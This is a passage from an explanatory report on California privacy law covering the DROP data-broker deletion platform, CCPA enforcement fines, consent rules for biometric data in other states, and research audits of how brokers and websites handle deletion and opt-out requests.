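3. The broker compares the details with its records and deletes what it finds, unless an exemption applies. It has up to 90 days in all, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. It must also keep a list that stops it from collecting or selling her data again.
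4. The broker reports one of four results, which Pillsbury, a law firm, lists as deleted, exempt, opted out or record not found.

A request waiting on 1 August could therefore have taken until 30 October. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) reports that more than 325,000 people had signed up by the summer and that the platform reached over 600 brokers. There is little evidence yet of how well brokers complied, because the agency still plans to review what they did in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026).

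| Step the customer takes | Her voiceprint at the call centre | Recordings already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion request to the call centre | Deleted, unless the call centre needs it for security | The call centre must normally tell the buyers to delete them |
| Right to limit | Kept, but only for permitted purposes | Unclear |
| Browser signal | No effect on its use for checking callers | Prevents further sales by the call centre |
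| DROP | No effect | Deleted if the buyer is a broker and finds a match |

From 1 January 2027, businesses must also let people opt out of some automated decisions. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. They do not cover an anger score that an agent only sees on a screen. If an outsourcing firm let software dismiss agents who sounded angry, the agents could opt out, because the CCPA also protects employees. The firm would not have to offer the opt-out if it let them appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. An earlier draft would also have let people stop their data being used to train systems that identify or profile people by their bodies, but the agency dropped that right.

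### Fines in California

CalPrivacy shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, who brought the Disney case and led the one against General Motors.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | Early 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied a browser signal only to the device that sent it, even when the user was logged in |
| Ford | March 2026 | $375,703 | Made people verify their identity to opt out |
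| General Motors | May 2026 | $12.75 million | Shared data from connected cars |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Shared website visitors' data with advertisers without offering an opt-out |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Failed to process browser signals |
| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987 | Widespread failures over online tracking |

Paul Weiss (2026) describes the Disney settlement, and Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* describes the claims against FedEx. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) covers most of the other cases. None of these six cases depended on face or voice data.

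The orders attached to the fines may matter more than the amounts. Hertz must test its opt-out systems every quarter, on different browsers and phones, and publish how many opt-outs arrive by browser signal. Filson, a clothing retailer that showed it could not pay a multi-million-dollar fine, must stop selling data to advertising companies or sharing it with them through online tracking until it can certify that it complies. For a firm that depends on advertising based on tracking, that order could cost more than the fine.

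CalPrivacy has also brought 17 actions against data brokers. In one, an Iowa broker settled claims that it demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. Another broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late.

### States that require consent first

Around 20 US states have comprehensive privacy laws, and most of them require consent before a business processes sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. In Connecticut, the call centre would have to ask the customer before making her voiceprint. In California, it could make the voiceprint after giving notice, and she would have to find the right link afterwards. Utah and Iowa are closer to California, requiring only notice and a chance to opt out. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is stricter than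 Connecticut's. It allows a business to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested, and bans selling it.

The definitions can undo some of this protection. Virginia requires consent for biometric data, and its definition mentions voiceprints but excludes audio recordings and "data generated therefrom". Software normally computes a voiceprint from a recording, so a call centre could argue that it needs no consent. Connecticut has a similar exclusion, but it does not apply to data generated to identify a specific person.

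A consent rule is easier to check than an opt-out rule. A regulator can ask a call centre for its record of a customer's consent, and without one the call centre cannot show that it complied. Under an opt-out rule, the regulator has to find people who tried to refuse and establish what the company did with their requests. Researchers have done a good deal of this work.

### When researchers sent the requests

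For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues set out in late 2025 to contact every data broker registered in California. They invented two people, with birth dates and working email addresses, and sent 322 deletion requests in one name and 358 opt-out requests in the other. They left out brokers with broken websites and those that demanded identification such as social security numbers, which the team was unwilling to fake.

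The rules require brokers to report the result of a deletion request, but only 97 (30%) did. Half of those that replied did so within three days, and about 5% missed the 45-day limit. For opt-outs, 22% of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which California forbids. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. Others confirmed deleting data that could never have existed, so a confirmation is not reliable evidence of deletion.

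Some brokers that didn't reply may have found no record without saying so, or may have treated the request as fake. Others may have considered the "thank you" page after an online form to be their answer. Not replying breaks the rules, but it doesn't prove that those brokers would have kept a real person's data. The researchers acknowledge they could not test deletion itself, because there was nothing to delete.

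An earlier study avoided part of that problem by sending requests in a researcher's own name. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues sent access requests to 454 data brokers from late 2024 to early 2025, and 43% never answered. Data brokers may be a poor guide to how a call centre would respond, though, because they have no customers to lose. Most older European studies of popular websites and apps, from 2016 to 2021, got replies from 55% to 93% of the companies they contacted.

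The two students who wrote to the brokers in 2025 spent about 20 hours on the opt-out requests and 25 on the deletion requests. CalPrivacy says a DROP request takes less than ten minutes, so the platform removes most of that work for Californians. People in other states still have to contact each broker or pay someone to do it.

### Whether websites obey the signal

Browser signals are easier to test because a program can visit thousands of sites and record how they respond. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from a crawl of 11,708 sites between December 2023 and April 2024. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and stored a visitor's opt-out status in a form the crawler could read, between 43% and 45% recorded the opt-out correctly everywhere they stored it.

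*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) measured the advertising cookies that sites placed on a visitor's computer in mid-2025. On sites subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act, switching on the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal reduced tracking cookies by 55%. But 39% of the sites whose privacy policies promised to honour GPC placed just as many advertising cookies as before. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers completed the opt-out process on 330 websites and nearly 30% of the requests failed.

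A third audit, by the privacy company webXray, covered more than 7,000 popular sites in March 2026 and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite the signal (PPC Land, 2026). According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, the company markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it has an interest in finding many. This audit and the 2024 study measured different things, so the similarity between the 2024 result and the 45% of sites that webXray's figure implies passed is not evidence of a trend.

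A cookie is also weaker evidence than an unanswered letter, because a site may set one without selling the data. Dawoud and colleagues present their results as leads for investigators, not as proof of violations.

None of these audits asked a company to erase a voiceprint or a face template, but such a test is feasible. Volunteers could enrol with a call centre, ask for erasure and ring again after the deadline. They could then make an access request, a check that van Kempen and colleagues suggest for future work on brokers. Because the call centre would know the volunteers as customers, the test would avoid the main weakness of using invented people.

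### Proving who you are

Before a company deletes someone's data, it needs some assurance that the request is genuine, so the person has to supply information the company may not have had. In the 2025 study, 45 of the 454 brokers asked for sensitive data such as a social security number or an identity document. Five asked for a selfie, and four of those used systems that required a live selfie and a picture of an official document. Someone worried about face recognition would have had to send these brokers a new picture of her face to learn whether they held data about her.

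About 95% of the brokers either didn't answer the researcher or held no data about her, so she usually gave out personal information for little in return. One broker pointed out that it "never had this information until receiving it in your email". Four of the six brokers that received a full social security number never replied.

Weak identity checks can also harm people by letting others obtain their data. In 2019 James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, sent companies access requests in his fiancée's name, with her consent. About a quarter of those that held data on her released it without verifying who was asking. Strict checks don't prevent every leak. One broker in the 2025 study asked for more proof than most, then sent the researcher a file containing all but one character of her housemate's driving licence number.

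The strength of an identity check should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. California requires no check for an opt-out, since a false opt-out does little harm. Releasing a recording to an impostor is serious and can't be undone. If a call centre erases the wrong customer's voiceprint, she usually just has to spend another 30 seconds enrolling again, so a light check seems enough. A fraudster might, however, have a victim's voiceprint erased so that the call centre falls back on a PIN he has already stolen. The call centre can reduce that risk by notifying the customer at the phone number or email address it already has.

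Proving identity is harder when a company knows people only by their faces. Clearview AI has asked people who want to be removed from its search results to upload a photograph, because it has no other way of finding them. Keeping them out is harder still. A broker that deletes an email address can store a scrambled version and reject the address if it turns up again, but a company that goes on collecting faces from the internet would have to keep a template of the face it had promised to delete.

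### Ways to ask for less

The simplest remedy is to use information the company already has. California's rules favour verifying people through an existing password-protected account, and forbid companies from requiring them to open one for this purpose. They also prohibit using the details in a request for anything else. In the EU, guidance from the European Data Protection Board discourages routinely demanding copies of identity cards. Without asking for new documents, a call centre could check a customer's voice against the voiceprint she wants erased, then delete both the voiceprint and the new sample.

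DROP also reduces disclosure by sending brokers hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from details such as an email address. A broker computes codes from its own records in the same way and looks for matches, so a broker that has never held the address learns almost nothing. The protection is weaker for phone numbers, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and a dishonest broker could compute the code for every one.

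Ordinary hashing doesn't work for matching faces and voices, because two scans of the same face never give identical numbers, and even a tiny difference in the input produces a completely different hash. A platform like DROP for biometric data would therefore have to receive templates or pictures, which would make it a valuable target for thieves.

Van Kempen and colleagues recommended in 2025 that legislators standardise the request process and limit the information a broker may demand. They also proposed random audits and a public record of complaints about each broker, so that people would know which brokers are likely to ignore them. California's brokers must have regular independent audits from 2028.
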